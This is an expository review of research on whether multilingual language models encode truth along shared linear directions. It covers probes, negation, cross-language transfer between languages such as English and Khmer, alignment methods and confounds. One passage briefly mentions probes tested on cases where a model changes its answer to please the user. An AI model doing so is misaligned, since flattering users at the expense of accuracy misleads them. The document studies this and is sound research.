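# Shared truth representations across languages in multilingual language models

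## What would it mean for a model to represent truth independently of language?

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained to predict text in many languages. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and in English these often differ systematically between true and false sentences. A very simple classifier given only these numbers can distinguish "The city of Paris is in France" from "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". More recently, researchers have asked whether the same holds in Arabic, Thai or Khmer, and if so, whether the model represents the distinction in the same way across all its languages or separately in each.

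Whether languages share a representation of truth matters in practice because labelled collections of true and false statements are mostly in English. If all languages share one, a classifier built from English examples could flag false statements in a language with no labelled statements. Otherwise, each language needs its own labels. Reading activations requires access to a model's internals, so nearly all the measurements come from open models, with roughly 3 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the measurements also rely on test sets translated from English.

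### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps in every layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then processes each token's vector separately. Information never flows from a later token to an earlier one, so only the vector of a sentence's last token can reflect the whole sentence.

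Each layer adds its output to the vector it received. The running sum across layers is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. In LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so it corresponds to a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

After the last layer, the output layer converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. This step is called the read-out. If the prompt asks whether a claim is true, the verdict depends on whether "TRUE" or "FALSE" gets the higher score. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, write the difference between the two scores as s = u · h, where h is the final hidden state and u is a fixed vector, the output weights for "TRUE" minus those for "FALSE". The dot product u · h multiplies the two vectors number by number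 and adds up the results. The verdict therefore depends on a single direction in the space of hidden states, and information about truth that is at right angles to that direction at the read-out has no effect on it.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train to predict some property of a text from hidden states alone. It never sees the text. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines it as a function from the model's representation of an input at a given layer to a property such as a word's part of speech. Here the property has two values, true and false. The researcher runs some hundreds or thousands of labelled statements through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and records one hidden state per statement, usually over the last token. A linear probe then assigns each statement a probability of being true:

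p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the statement's hidden state, μ is the average hidden state over the training statements, and w is a vector that training adjusts until the probabilities fit the labels. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use this form of logistic regression in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* and call w the truth direction of the layer. The further a hidden state lies along w, the higher the probability the probe gives that the statement is true.

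A simpler method, used in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), needs no training. It takes the mean hidden state of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the mean for the false statements, μ⁻, to get a direction θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The score of a statement with hidden state h is θ · h. The two methods can give different directions if the hidden states also vary with a feature unrelated to truth, and that feature's direction is not at right angles to the direction of truth. Logistic regression then tilts w to cancel the interference, which helps to classify the training data but moves w away from the direction along which truth varies. The difference of means stays close to that direction.

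### The truth direction in English

Marks and Tegmark made the truth direction a standard object of study. They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) on deliberately simple statements about cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. To find where in the network to look, they used a prompt ending in the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and a true version that replaced Chicago with Toronto. They ran the false prompt repeatedly, each time replacing one hidden state with its counterpart from the true prompt, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". Three groups of hidden states mattered: those over the city's name, those over the statement's last word and full stop, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Marks and Tegmark took the second group to hold a summary of whether the statement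 is true, which is why most later studies read the statement's final token.

Probes fitted at that position generalized across subjects. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the statements about Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. Negated statements help test whether a probe detects truth or just likely text, because the likely completion of a negated statement tends to be false. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the 70-billion-parameter model rates "France" the most probable country. Probes trained only to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets of negated statements.

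Marks and Tegmark also shifted hidden states along the directions they had found. They scored the effect from 0, meaning no change in the model's answer, to 1, meaning the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. Logistic regression on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified statements about equally well. However, the direction from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, perhaps because likelihood and truth almost coincide in the statements about Spanish words used in the test. Changing the model's answer is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth, unless the test statements separate truth from properties that usually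 accompany it.

Negation had already caused trouble. Azaria and Mitchell had trained an early and influential probe on statements without the word "not", and Herrmann and Levinstein report that its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once negated statements came in. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with a truth subspace of two dimensions. They approximate the hidden state of a statement as

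h ≈ μ + τ·g + τ·p·s

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction. The vector s also separates true from false, but it flips under negation. In LLaMA3-8B, g separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one; 0.5 is guessing.) Along s the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, which means that the order had reversed. Classifiers trained on both kinds of statement reached about 94% accuracy on topics they had not seen, and the same two-dimensional pattern appeared in models from the Gemma and Mistral families. A small test on German translations also went well.

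The formula shows why the early probe failed. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction g + s, because p is always +1. For negated statements, the step from false to true is 2(g − s), and its dot product with the learned direction is 2(|g|² − |s|²). If g and s are equally long, this is zero and the probe performs at chance. If s is longer, it is negative and the probe misclassifies nearly all negated statements.

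Measurements from 2026 closely match this, but they also show a limit of the idea, because the truth direction varies with the layer, the kind of task, and whether the prompt tells the model to judge correctness. Poulis and colleagues followed the two directions through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 0.1, and probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions explained about equal shares. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the probes worked on both kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of it. For arithmetic, a usable direction appeared only in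 later layers. For simple facts, the direction found with a bare statement was almost at right angles to the one found when the prompt asked "Is the following correct?". Any comparison between languages has to hold layer, task and prompt constant, or their effects could be mistaken for differences between languages.

It is less clear why a text predictor would develop such a direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose one possible mechanism in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a small one-layer model on text in which true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. A model can predict such text better if it tracks whether the text so far has been accurate. Their model first memorised individual facts and only much later came to separate true statements from false ones along a line. Even if real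 models learn in a similar way, this doesn't settle whether they use the same direction across languages. Most documents are in one language, so a model could track accuracy with a separate direction for each language.

### Which property the labels describe

Studies in this field apply their labels to different things, and three of these are easy to confuse. The first is the truth of a statement written by someone other than the model, which Marks and Tegmark measured. They explicitly exclude question answering, so in their usage "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value.

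A probe can also be trained to predict whether the model's own answer is correct. The model answers a question, the researcher checks the answer, and the probe predicts the result. Poulis and colleagues treat this as a separate line of work because it concerns the truth of outputs, not inputs. A probe could succeed at it by detecting hesitation or the difficulty of the question, neither of which shows whether an input statement is true. Some multilingual studies label question-answer pairs. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), a study of detecting made-up answers, translates English pairs into French, Bangla and Amharic.

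Lastly, some questions have no correct answer. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, built one dataset of questions about real and invented entities, and another in which half the questions rest on a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?". Their third dataset consists of ordinary true and false statements in eight languages. They group all three under "knowledge boundaries", but a model that recognises an invented name does not necessarily represent whether it is true that Paris is in France. Evidence from English suggests that findings about one such property may not apply to another. Probes trained on one dataset transfer poorly to datasets that call for different skills, according to the review of earlier work in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026).

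### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096. Two true English statements lie at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The difference of means is (4, 0), so the probe uses only the first coordinate. It labels a statement true if that coordinate is above 0, which classifies all four statements correctly.

A second language might have the English points shifted by (5, 0), and a third might have the English points rotated by 90 degrees about the origin.

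| Language | True points | False points | Accuracy of English probe | AUROC of English probe | Accuracy of the language's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | 100% | 1.0 | 100% |
| Second (shifted) | (7, 1), (7, −1) | (3, 1), (3, −1) | 50% | 1.0 | 100% |
| Third (turned) | (−1, 2), (1, 2) | (−1, −2), (1, −2) | 50% | 0.5 | 100% |

In the shifted language, every first coordinate is above 0, so the English probe labels every statement true and is right half the time. But the true statements score 7 and the false ones 3, so AUROC, which depends only on how statements are ranked and not on a threshold, stays at 1.0. In the turned language, the true statements score −1 and 1, and so do the false ones, so the English probe can't distinguish them. The second coordinate still separates them completely, and a new probe can easily be trained to use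 it.

Accuracy is 50% in both cases, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish a misplaced threshold from a direction that points elsewhere. The two cases also need different repairs. The mean shift described by Xiao and colleagues adds the difference between the two languages' averages to every point of the new language. In the shifted language that difference is (−5, 0), and adding it restores the English positions exactly. In the turned language the average is already (0, 0), so the mean shift changes nothing and only a turn back by 90 degrees will help. Ahmad and colleagues, who fit such rotations to real models, point out that a shift alone cannot change a ranking when the read-out is linear. If the third language were turned by 180 degrees instead, the AUROC would be near 0. The English direction would still carry all the information but with its sign reversed, as happened with negated statements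 in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

### Four claims about a shared representation

The weakest claim that could be called a shared representation is that truth can be decoded within each language. To support it, a researcher trains a probe on labelled statements in, say, Turkish and tests it on other Turkish statements. The test statements must be new because a hidden state usually has more dimensions than there are training examples, which lets a linear probe fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. Belinkov describes a control in which researchers also train the probe on randomised labels and judge it by the gap between its performance on the real task and on the random one.

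Separate probes for each language cannot establish more than this, however accurate they are. Every language in the table has a perfect probe, yet the directions for English and the third language are at right angles. Each probe is trained to find a direction that works on its own language's data, without comparing it to the directions for other languages.

A stronger claim is that a probe trained in one language works in another. Testing this requires zero-shot transfer, in which the researcher trains the probe on English and applies it unchanged to a language from which it has had no labelled examples. If the test sets are translations, all versions of a statement should be kept together in either the training data or the test data, as Ahmad and colleagues do. Otherwise, the probe may have been trained on the same fact in English. Both accuracy and AUROC are worth reporting, because a uniform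 shift in a language's probe scores can lower accuracy without changing AUROC.

A probe can transfer successfully between languages even if they represent truth quite differently. If the third language were rotated by 45 degrees instead of 90, the English probe would still classify all four points correctly, as it would at any angle up to about 63 degrees. A probe can also fail to transfer when a shared direction exists. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes on several kinds of truth in English, from definitions to fiction. These probes did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on cases where a model changes its answer to please the user. But a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them, so there was a common direction that training on a single kind had missed. Training on a single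 language could likewise miss a direction that several languages share.

Another possible claim is that the languages match after a shift or a rotation. This concerns the arrangement of whole sets of points, whereas transfer concerns only one direction through them. A language whose points are a rotated copy of the English ones can therefore fail at transfer and still match English perfectly after a rotation. Testing the claim requires parallel data, meaning the same sentences in both languages. The researcher fits the shift or rotation on some pairs, then checks on other sentences whether true and false statements land where the English ones do. The fit should not use the truth labels. Any direction can be rotated onto any other, so a rotation that makes the labels agree would always exist and would show nothing about the model. A useful control scrambles the pairs so that each sentence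 has the wrong translation. If the languages still match, the match did not depend on meaning.

None of this shows that the model uses the shared representation when it answers, which is the strongest of the four claims. Belinkov points out that the probe and the model are trained separately, so a successful probe shows what information the hidden states contain but not whether the model's predictions depend on it. Herrmann and Levinstein list use as a separate requirement for belief, alongside accuracy, coherence and uniformity. Uniformity requires the same decoding scheme to work across subjects such as geography and arithmetic, and they count a direction that flips from one subject to another as a different scheme. The requirement extends naturally to languages.

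To show that a model uses a truth direction, researchers have to intervene on it. They might take the direction found in English, push hidden states along it while the model judges a claim in Arabic, and check whether the verdict changes as predicted and whether an equal push in an unrelated direction has less effect. In a related experiment, Ying and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B along different truth directions while it chose between correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the model's preference for the correct answer by an average of 0.05 in log-probability. The general direction, which decoded truth well across every kind they tested, lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and Ying and colleagues note that the general direction also mixes in variation from the cases of pleasing the user. Still, the most widely shared direction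 may be a by-product of several narrower ones that the model's answers depend on.

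## Does a truth probe trained in one language work in another?

Truth probes trained on a model's middle layers usually transfer between languages, but they lose some accuracy. The size of the loss is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on the layer and the baseline for comparison, and because names or numbers that stay the same in translation can make transfer look better than it is.

### A small test in German

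Bürger and colleagues included a German test in their study of the two-dimensional truth subspace. They took the first 50 statements from each of six English datasets, on city locations, Spanish word meanings, chemical element symbols, animal classes, inventors' home countries, and miscellaneous scientific facts. They added the negation of each statement and translated everything with DeepL, a machine translation service. This gave 600 German statements, such as "Die Stadt Ajmer liegt in Russland" (the city of Ajmer is in Russia). Bürger, a native German speaker, checked the translations.

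They then trained four classifiers on English statements alone and applied them unchanged to the German ones. The first two were logistic regression and the difference of means. The third, contrast-consistent search, needs no truth labels and looks for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. The fourth was Bürger and colleagues' own method, TTPD. It finds the general truth direction g and a second direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, then fits a logistic regression to each statement's position along these two directions.

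On English statements about new topics, accuracy was 94.6% for logistic regression, 93.9% for TTPD, 92.2% for the difference of means and 84.8% for contrast-consistent search. TTPD scored only a few percentage points lower on the German statements than on their English counterparts. The truth subspace remained two-dimensional when German was added. A principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much of the variation they explain, found no significant third direction.

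The negated statements make this test more informative than its size suggests. A classifier that relies only on how often "Bhopal" and "India" occur together can't label both "Bhopal is in India" and "Bhopal is not in India" correctly.

Still, German is an easy case because it is closely related to English, uses the same alphabet and keeps most names unchanged. Bürger and colleagues also drew their English training data from the same six datasets, so it probably included English versions of some of the German test statements.

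### Three multilingual datasets

Xiao and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 13 languages, three datasets and models of up to 72 billion parameters. Only one of the datasets, TrueFalseMultiLang, labels statements as true or false. To build it, they used GPT-4o to translate Azaria and Mitchell's 6,085 English statements into Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, French, Indonesian and Thai, and linguists checked the results. The statements are affirmative, so the dataset lacks the negated statements that the German test used to check for name associations.

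FreshQAParallel is a set of questions labeled by whether they rest on a false premise. For each question in FreshQA, an existing English collection, human annotators wrote a version with the opposite kind of premise. GPT-4o then translated the questions into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao, which gave 1,200 per language. Under the annotators' strict definition, "How many children does Leonardo DiCaprio have?" has no false premise, because the answer can be zero, but "How old is Leonardo DiCaprio's second kid?" does, because it assumes children who don't exist. Detecting a false premise requires comparing an unstated claim with known facts, so it is close, but not identical, to judging whether a statement is true.

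SeaRefuse is a dataset of questions labeled as answerable or unanswerable, and the unanswerable questions concern people, places or works that do not exist. The answerable questions come from existing collections in English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. Xiao and colleagues made unanswerable ones either by replacing a name in a real question with an invented name or by having GPT-4o write a 120-word story about an invented entity and then four questions about it. The dataset has about 64,000 training questions and 1,200 test questions per language.

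### Transfer across layers and languages

For every layer and language, Xiao and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden state of a question's last token and tested it on all the other languages. Their detailed results for Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's open 28-layer model, cover the premise questions in seven languages. These results show whether a probe that detects false premises transfers between languages, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a probe that separates true from false statements does.

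Transfer was worst at layer 3, where the Chinese probe scored 91% on Chinese but between 25% and 28% on every other language, and the Vietnamese probe scored 86% on Vietnamese but at most 49% on the others. Transfer was best at layer 19, where the lowest score for any pair of languages was 72%. The table gives accuracies at layer 19, and its last column averages the scores of the six probes trained in other languages.

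| Test language | Its own probe | English probe | Khmer probe | Average of the six other probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89% | – | 80% | 83% |
| Chinese | 88% | 83% | 77% | 82% |
| Vietnamese | 84% | 81% | 78% | 81% |
| Thai | 85% | 79% | 77% | 79% |
| Khmer | 81% | 79% | – | 76% |
| Indonesian | 85% | 85% | 81% | 84% |
| Malay | 86% | 83% | 81% | 83% |

Averaged over the seven languages, a probe scores 85% when tested on the language it was trained on and 81% when tested on another. In Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Qwen models, transfer was poor in the earliest layers, peaked in the middle layers of Llama and somewhat later in Qwen, and declined again in the last layers. Early transfer was probably poor because those layers still mostly represent the particular words of each language.

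Transfer between languages also depends on which tokens the probe uses. When Xiao and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a question instead of using only the last token's, accuracy across languages fell from 84.0% to 79.5%, while accuracy within a language hardly changed (from 86.8% to 86.1%). An average over all tokens retains more information about the individual words, which differ between languages.

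A probe that gives the same answer to every question may score much better than 50% here, which would make the accuracies less impressive. Xiao and colleagues report using about 480 parallel pairs to fit their alignment methods, which is 80% of 600 questions. Their scores for the models' answers to false-premise questions are all multiples of 1/147, which suggests that 147 questions had false premises. If the probes used the same 600 questions, about a quarter of the premises were false. A probe that labelled every premise sound would then score about 75%, and one that labelled every premise false would score about 25%. The results at layer 3 fit this closely. The Chinese probe scores just above 25% on other languages, and the Khmer probe scores between 74% and 76% on all seven languages, including Khmer.

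This is an inference from the numbers, and Xiao and colleagues do not state it. If it is right, probes at layer 19 beat guessing by about 10 points in their own language and about 6 in others. Transfer would preserve only roughly 60% of the advantage over guessing, even though the raw accuracies (85% in the same language, 81% in others) make the loss look small. AUROC would settle the question because it does not depend on the proportion of false premises.

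### Do languages with little data transfer better?

Xiao and colleagues report that probes trained on high-resource languages, which have a lot of text in a model's training data, were accurate in their own language but transferred poorly to low-resource languages, which have little. Even at the best layer, the English probe's accuracy dropped from 89% on English to 79% on Khmer. The Khmer probe lost far less accuracy on other languages. They infer that the features that distinguish sound from false premises in a low-resource language also exist in the representations of high-resource languages, but not the other way round.

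In the table, the English probe scores 79% on Khmer and the Khmer probe scores 80% on English, so transfer is almost equally good in both directions. The English probe's score drops by 10 points and the Khmer probe's by only one because the English probe starts from a higher score in its own language, 89% compared with 81%.

Comparing a transferred probe with the test language's own probe is more informative, because a language whose hidden states contain less usable information limits every probe applied to it. The English probe scores 2 points below the Khmer probe on Khmer, while the Khmer probe scores 9 points below the English probe on English. On average, probes from other languages score 5 points below Khmer's own probe on Khmer, and the Khmer probe scores 7 points below the other languages' own probes. Of the seven probes, the Khmer one has the lowest average accuracy on other languages,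 at 79%. The Thai probe has the highest, at 85%, which is also its accuracy on Thai. Probes therefore differ in how well they transfer, but the differences don't closely follow the amount of training data.

Xiao and colleagues also point to the Khmer probe's consistency across layers and languages. But the baseline may be 75%, and if the Khmer probe at layer 3 labels nearly every premise sound, it will score close to that in every language for reasons unrelated to shared features.

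Research on grammar has a similar problem. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports on probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical subject-verb agreement in 17 languages, all in the small multilingual model XGLM-1.7B. Transfer was worse between languages that differed more in structure, with a correlation of −0.66 over all 272 ordered pairs. In four of the languages, however, the probe performed at chance even on its own language, so its transfer results can't show anything about what that language shares with others. Without those four, the correlation weakened to −0.47, and structural distance explained 22% of the variation in transfer instead of 43%.

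*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), another grammar study, found the opposite asymmetry. Probes trained on English generalized to languages as distant as Japanese and Chinese, while probes trained on other languages transferred less well. The proposed explanation is that English dominates the training data. Because the study tested grammar rather than truth, it doesn't directly refute Xiao and colleagues, but it is evidence against better transfer from low-resource languages being a general feature of multilingual models.

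### Separate axes for language and truth

Xiao and colleagues' main evidence for true and false statements themselves is a three-dimensional plot. They applied linear discriminant analysis to Qwen2.5-7B's layer 19 hidden states for the statements in TrueFalseMultiLang. This method finds directions along which labelled groups lie far apart relative to the spread within each group. They pooled the statements from all eight languages and ran the analysis three times, labelling the statements by language, by combination of topic and truth value, and by truth value alone. The plot uses one axis from each analysis.

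In the plot, the languages are spread along the language axis, and the statements form parallel arrangements within each language. A single, almost horizontal plane separates true from false statements across languages and topics. The results for SeaRefuse were similar, with questions about real entities on one side and questions about invented ones on the other.

The picture is good evidence that a common direction can separate true from false in these eight languages. It is weaker evidence that a probe trained in one language works in another, because the analysis used truth labels from every language. As with the different kinds of truth in English that Ying and colleagues studied, a probe trained on English alone might not find the direction that works for all the languages. The picture also can't show whether changing the language leaves the truth score unchanged, because its three axes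 always appear perpendicular, whatever the angles between the directions in the model.

Languages remain easy to tell apart in the middle layers, even though Xiao and colleagues describe these layers as a unified knowledge space. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that linear probes identified the language of a text with over 90% accuracy in every layer after the initial embedding, in six models and five languages. Truth may have a similar direction in several languages while other directions still separate them.

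### Moving one language onto another

If the languages have the same arrangement in different places, it should be possible to improve transfer by moving one onto the other. Xiao and colleagues tried two ways of doing this without training the model or using truth labels. The simpler one is mean shifting, the repair that worked for the shifted language in the two-dimensional example. It turns each hidden state x in the new language into

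x′ = x + (μ_probe − μ_new)

Here μ_probe is the average hidden state in the language on which they trained the probe, and μ_new is the average in the new language. A linear probe with weights w then gives the score

w · x′ = w · x + w · (μ_probe − μ_new)

The last term is the same for every sentence, so mean shifting can correct a misplaced threshold but doesn't change AUROC. So the increase in accuracy after mean shifting is how much of the loss came from the threshold.

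In an experiment with English, Thai and Chinese, most of that increase came in the early layers, where probes transferred poorly without alignment. The middle column below gives accuracy when the averages come from translations of the same questions. For the last column, Xiao and colleagues averaged over about 7,000 SeaRefuse questions per language, which are not translations of one another.

| Layer | No alignment | Mean shift with parallel questions | Mean shift with unrelated questions |
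|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.1% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 66.3% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| 17 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| 18 | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.6% |

Mean shifting raised the score at layer 4 by more than 22 points, to 75.6%. If three quarters of the premises are sound, a probe would score about the same by calling every premise sound, so mean shifting may have done little more than change the probe's default answer from the wrong one to the right one. At layers 17 and 18, where transfer works best, it added about one point or less, so a misplaced threshold explains little of the loss there.

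Thresholds can also fail within English. Bürger and colleagues found about 200 misclassified statements about cities, nearly all of them false. The true and false statements separated perfectly along the general truth direction, but the threshold came from other topics and did not suit this one.

The results with unrelated questions are useful in practice because ordinary text is much easier to find than translations. But the shift moves the threshold to the wrong place if one sample contains a larger share of true statements than the other, because that sample's average lies further along the truth direction.

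The other method of Xiao and colleagues, which they call linear projection, fits a matrix W to pairs of translations. The rows of X_new hold the hidden states of sentences in the new language, and the rows of X_probe hold those of their translations in the probe's language. W is the matrix that minimises the total squared error

‖X_probe − X_new W‖²

and the solution is W = X_new⁺ X_probe, where X_new⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X_new, a generalization of the ordinary matrix inverse. To project a new Khmer question into the English space, the method approximates its hidden state by a weighted sum of the Khmer training states. It then takes the same weighted sum of their English counterparts. Any part of the hidden state that no combination of the training states can reproduce drops out.

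Averaged over languages, linear projection nearly closed the gap between transferred probes and probes trained in the target language, while mean shifting closed less of it. Xiao and colleagues conclude that hidden states differ across languages in orientation and stretching as well as in their averages. This is plausible, but with a few hundred pairs and several thousand dimensions, the projection matrix W can match the training sentences almost perfectly however the languages are related, so only its success on new questions counts as evidence. Because W can also stretch, compress and mix directions, a close match after fitting it is weaker evidence for a common geometry than a match after the rotation that Ahmad and colleagues tested, which keeps all distances fixed.

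A probe trained in another language sometimes outperformed one trained in the target language. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best results for Thai (88.3%) and Malay (88.6%) came from projecting their hidden states into the Chinese space and applying the Chinese probe from layer 30. A Malay probe worked best for Khmer (88.2%), and a Thai probe worked best for Lao (86.6%). Each score is the highest among many combinations of layer and language, so these scores are somewhat too high if the combinations were chosen using the test questions.

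### Why a Khmer probe can do better on English

Probes trained on Khmer were more accurate on the other languages, after projection into the Khmer space, than on Khmer itself. Xiao and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalization and suggest that the projection removes noise. In their view, English hidden states contain many details irrelevant to the task, such as syntax, while Khmer hidden states keep only the more general features because the model had limited Khmer training data.

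To test this, they measured how many directions the hidden states occupy. Effective dimensionality is the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variation. The participation ratio is (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴, where the singular values σᵢ of the centred data measure its spread along each component. This ratio equals the number of dimensions if the variation is spread equally over them, and 1 if it all lies along one dimension.

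| Hidden states | Effective dimensionality | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| English | 116 | 26.3 |
| English projected into the Khmer space | 87 | 19.3 |
| Khmer | 103 | 15.9 |
| Khmer projected into the English space | 97 | 18.1 |

English becomes more compact when mapped into the Khmer space, but effective dimensionality also falls when Khmer is mapped into the English space. This is unsurprising, because the map discards any variation that the training sentences cannot reproduce. None of these numbers shows that discarding this variation caused the errors.

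The model may represent English questions more clearly than Khmer ones, which would explain the result without any noise removal. Suppose that true premises lie at +1 along a shared direction and false ones at −1, equally often, with random noise around both. A probe with its threshold at 0 is right 81% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of 1.14, and 89% of the time if it is 0.82. The same probe can therefore do better on English than on the language it was trained on just because the English points are less scattered.

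The model's answers suggest that it handles Khmer less well than English. Xiao and colleagues gave questions with false premises to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions. Without a hint that the premise might be false, it dealt correctly with 30.6% of them in English, 8.2% in Khmer and 0.7% in Lao. With the hint, these figures rose to 41.5%, 11.6% and 2.0%. The largest gain was in Vietnamese, from 19.7% to 44.2%. In the 72-billion-parameter version, the same hint raised the figure for Malay from 55.8% to 73.5%.

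Xiao and colleagues take these gains as a sign that the models have information about false premises that they fail to use when answering. The experiment alone can't establish this because every question had a false premise, so a hint that made the models more likely to reject any premise would raise the score just as well. Testing the same hint on questions with true premises would separate the two explanations.

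### Fine-tuning on translated questions

Fine-tuning models on translation, meaning training them further on a smaller dataset, also improved transfer. Xiao and colleagues took English questions from SeaRefuse, had GPT-4o translate them, and trained models to translate between the versions. The models received no answers to the questions. After training on translation from Khmer to English, the average accuracy of probes across languages in Qwen2.5-7B rose by 2.3 points at the best layer, to 88%. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on Khmer to Thai or on Lao to English raised accuracy in the upper layers by more than 10 points. The representations of different languages normally diverge again in those layers before the model produces its output, so training on translation may have kept them closer together.

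Chinese unexpectedly benefited most when Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on Khmer and English. On the SeaRefuse test questions, the accuracy of the Chinese probes rose from 93.6% to 95.9%, while English, Indonesian and Thai gained less than half a point and Vietnamese fell by a quarter of a point. Xiao and colleagues hypothesize that unanswerable questions in Khmer activate safety mechanisms tied to the model's primary languages, which they liken to self-defence. The results don't test this hypothesis. Fine-tuning on answerable questions alone would help test it, because the Chinese gain should disappear if the hypothesis is right.

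### What else could produce transfer

A probe can score well in a second language because parts of the text are the same in both. The statement "Indium has the symbol As" keeps the same element name and symbol in German, and a statement about the Spanish word "uno" keeps "uno" in every translation. Dates and people's names also often stay the same. If a name occurs mostly in true statements, a probe can learn to use the name as a cue and will then appear to transfer. Datasets in which each name occurs equally often in true and false statements remove this cue.

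Indonesian and Malay are closely related and share many words, so they suggest how much shared vocabulary can help a probe transfer. At layer 3 of Qwen2.5-7B, where most transfer fails, the Indonesian and Malay probes each scored 80% on the other language, close to the 83% and 81% they scored on their own. The English probe scored only 69% on Indonesian and 65% on Malay at that layer. Good transfer between related languages in the early layers therefore doesn't require an abstract representation of truth.

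Script matters less by layer 19. Compared with each language's own probe, the English probe lost 0 to 3 points on Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay, which use the Latin alphabet, and 2 to 6 points on Chinese, Thai and Khmer, which do not. Letters shared with English can't explain most of the transfer to Chinese, Thai and Khmer. The small remaining difference may not be due to script, because languages with other scripts also differ from English in vocabulary, grammar and amount of training data.

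*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* tests whether probes can detect if a model's own answers are faithful to a source text in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Probes trained on Hindi transferred better than probes trained on English in all six comparisons. The paper raises shared script and vocabulary as a possible explanation. But the Hinglish questions were Hindi questions with some of the content words replaced by English ones, and the Hindi training data contained the originals. The advantage of Hindi could therefore also come from repeated questions.

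A more direct check is to train a classifier on the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes such a test for the English datasets of Marks and Tegmark, in which the classifier receives short sequences of words or characters and no hidden states. It scored close to 50% on most of the datasets. When trained on comparisons of numbers, it scored 49% on the statements about Spanish words, while the published probes reached 97%. When trained on statements about cities and tested on their negations, it scored only 35%. A researcher could apply the same method between languages by training the wording classifier on English, testing it on the translations, and counting only the probe's advantage over it as evidence of something beyond copied text.

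Translation causes another problem, because a translated dataset still covers facts chosen for English readers. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models on a professionally translated benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The models handled questions about universal knowledge better across languages than questions that depend on context or time. They did best in English and worst in Basque, though the differences between languages were smaller than expected. The study tested the models' answers, not their hidden states, but if probes follow the same pattern, tests built on chemical symbols and well-known cities will overestimate transfer for local facts recorded mainly in the local language.

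SeaRefuse comes closest to removing the effects of translation, since its answerable questions come from collections in each language and mention different entities. Probes for its labels reached 93% to 97% accuracy in the five languages even before fine-tuning. But these results are for each language separately, and the labels concern whether an entity exists, not whether a statement is true. GPT-4o generated some of the unanswerable questions, while the answerable ones come from older collections, so a probe could partly be detecting a difference in style. A stricter test of transfer would use true and false statements that native speakers wrote separately in each language about local subjects, with a negated version of each.

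## Does the signal that a model's own answer is correct carry over between languages?

A true statement stays true in translation, so the same labels can be used for every language, but this doesn't work for labels that record whether the model's own answer is correct. If a model names the right actor in English and the wrong one in Japanese, the same question has opposite labels in the two languages.

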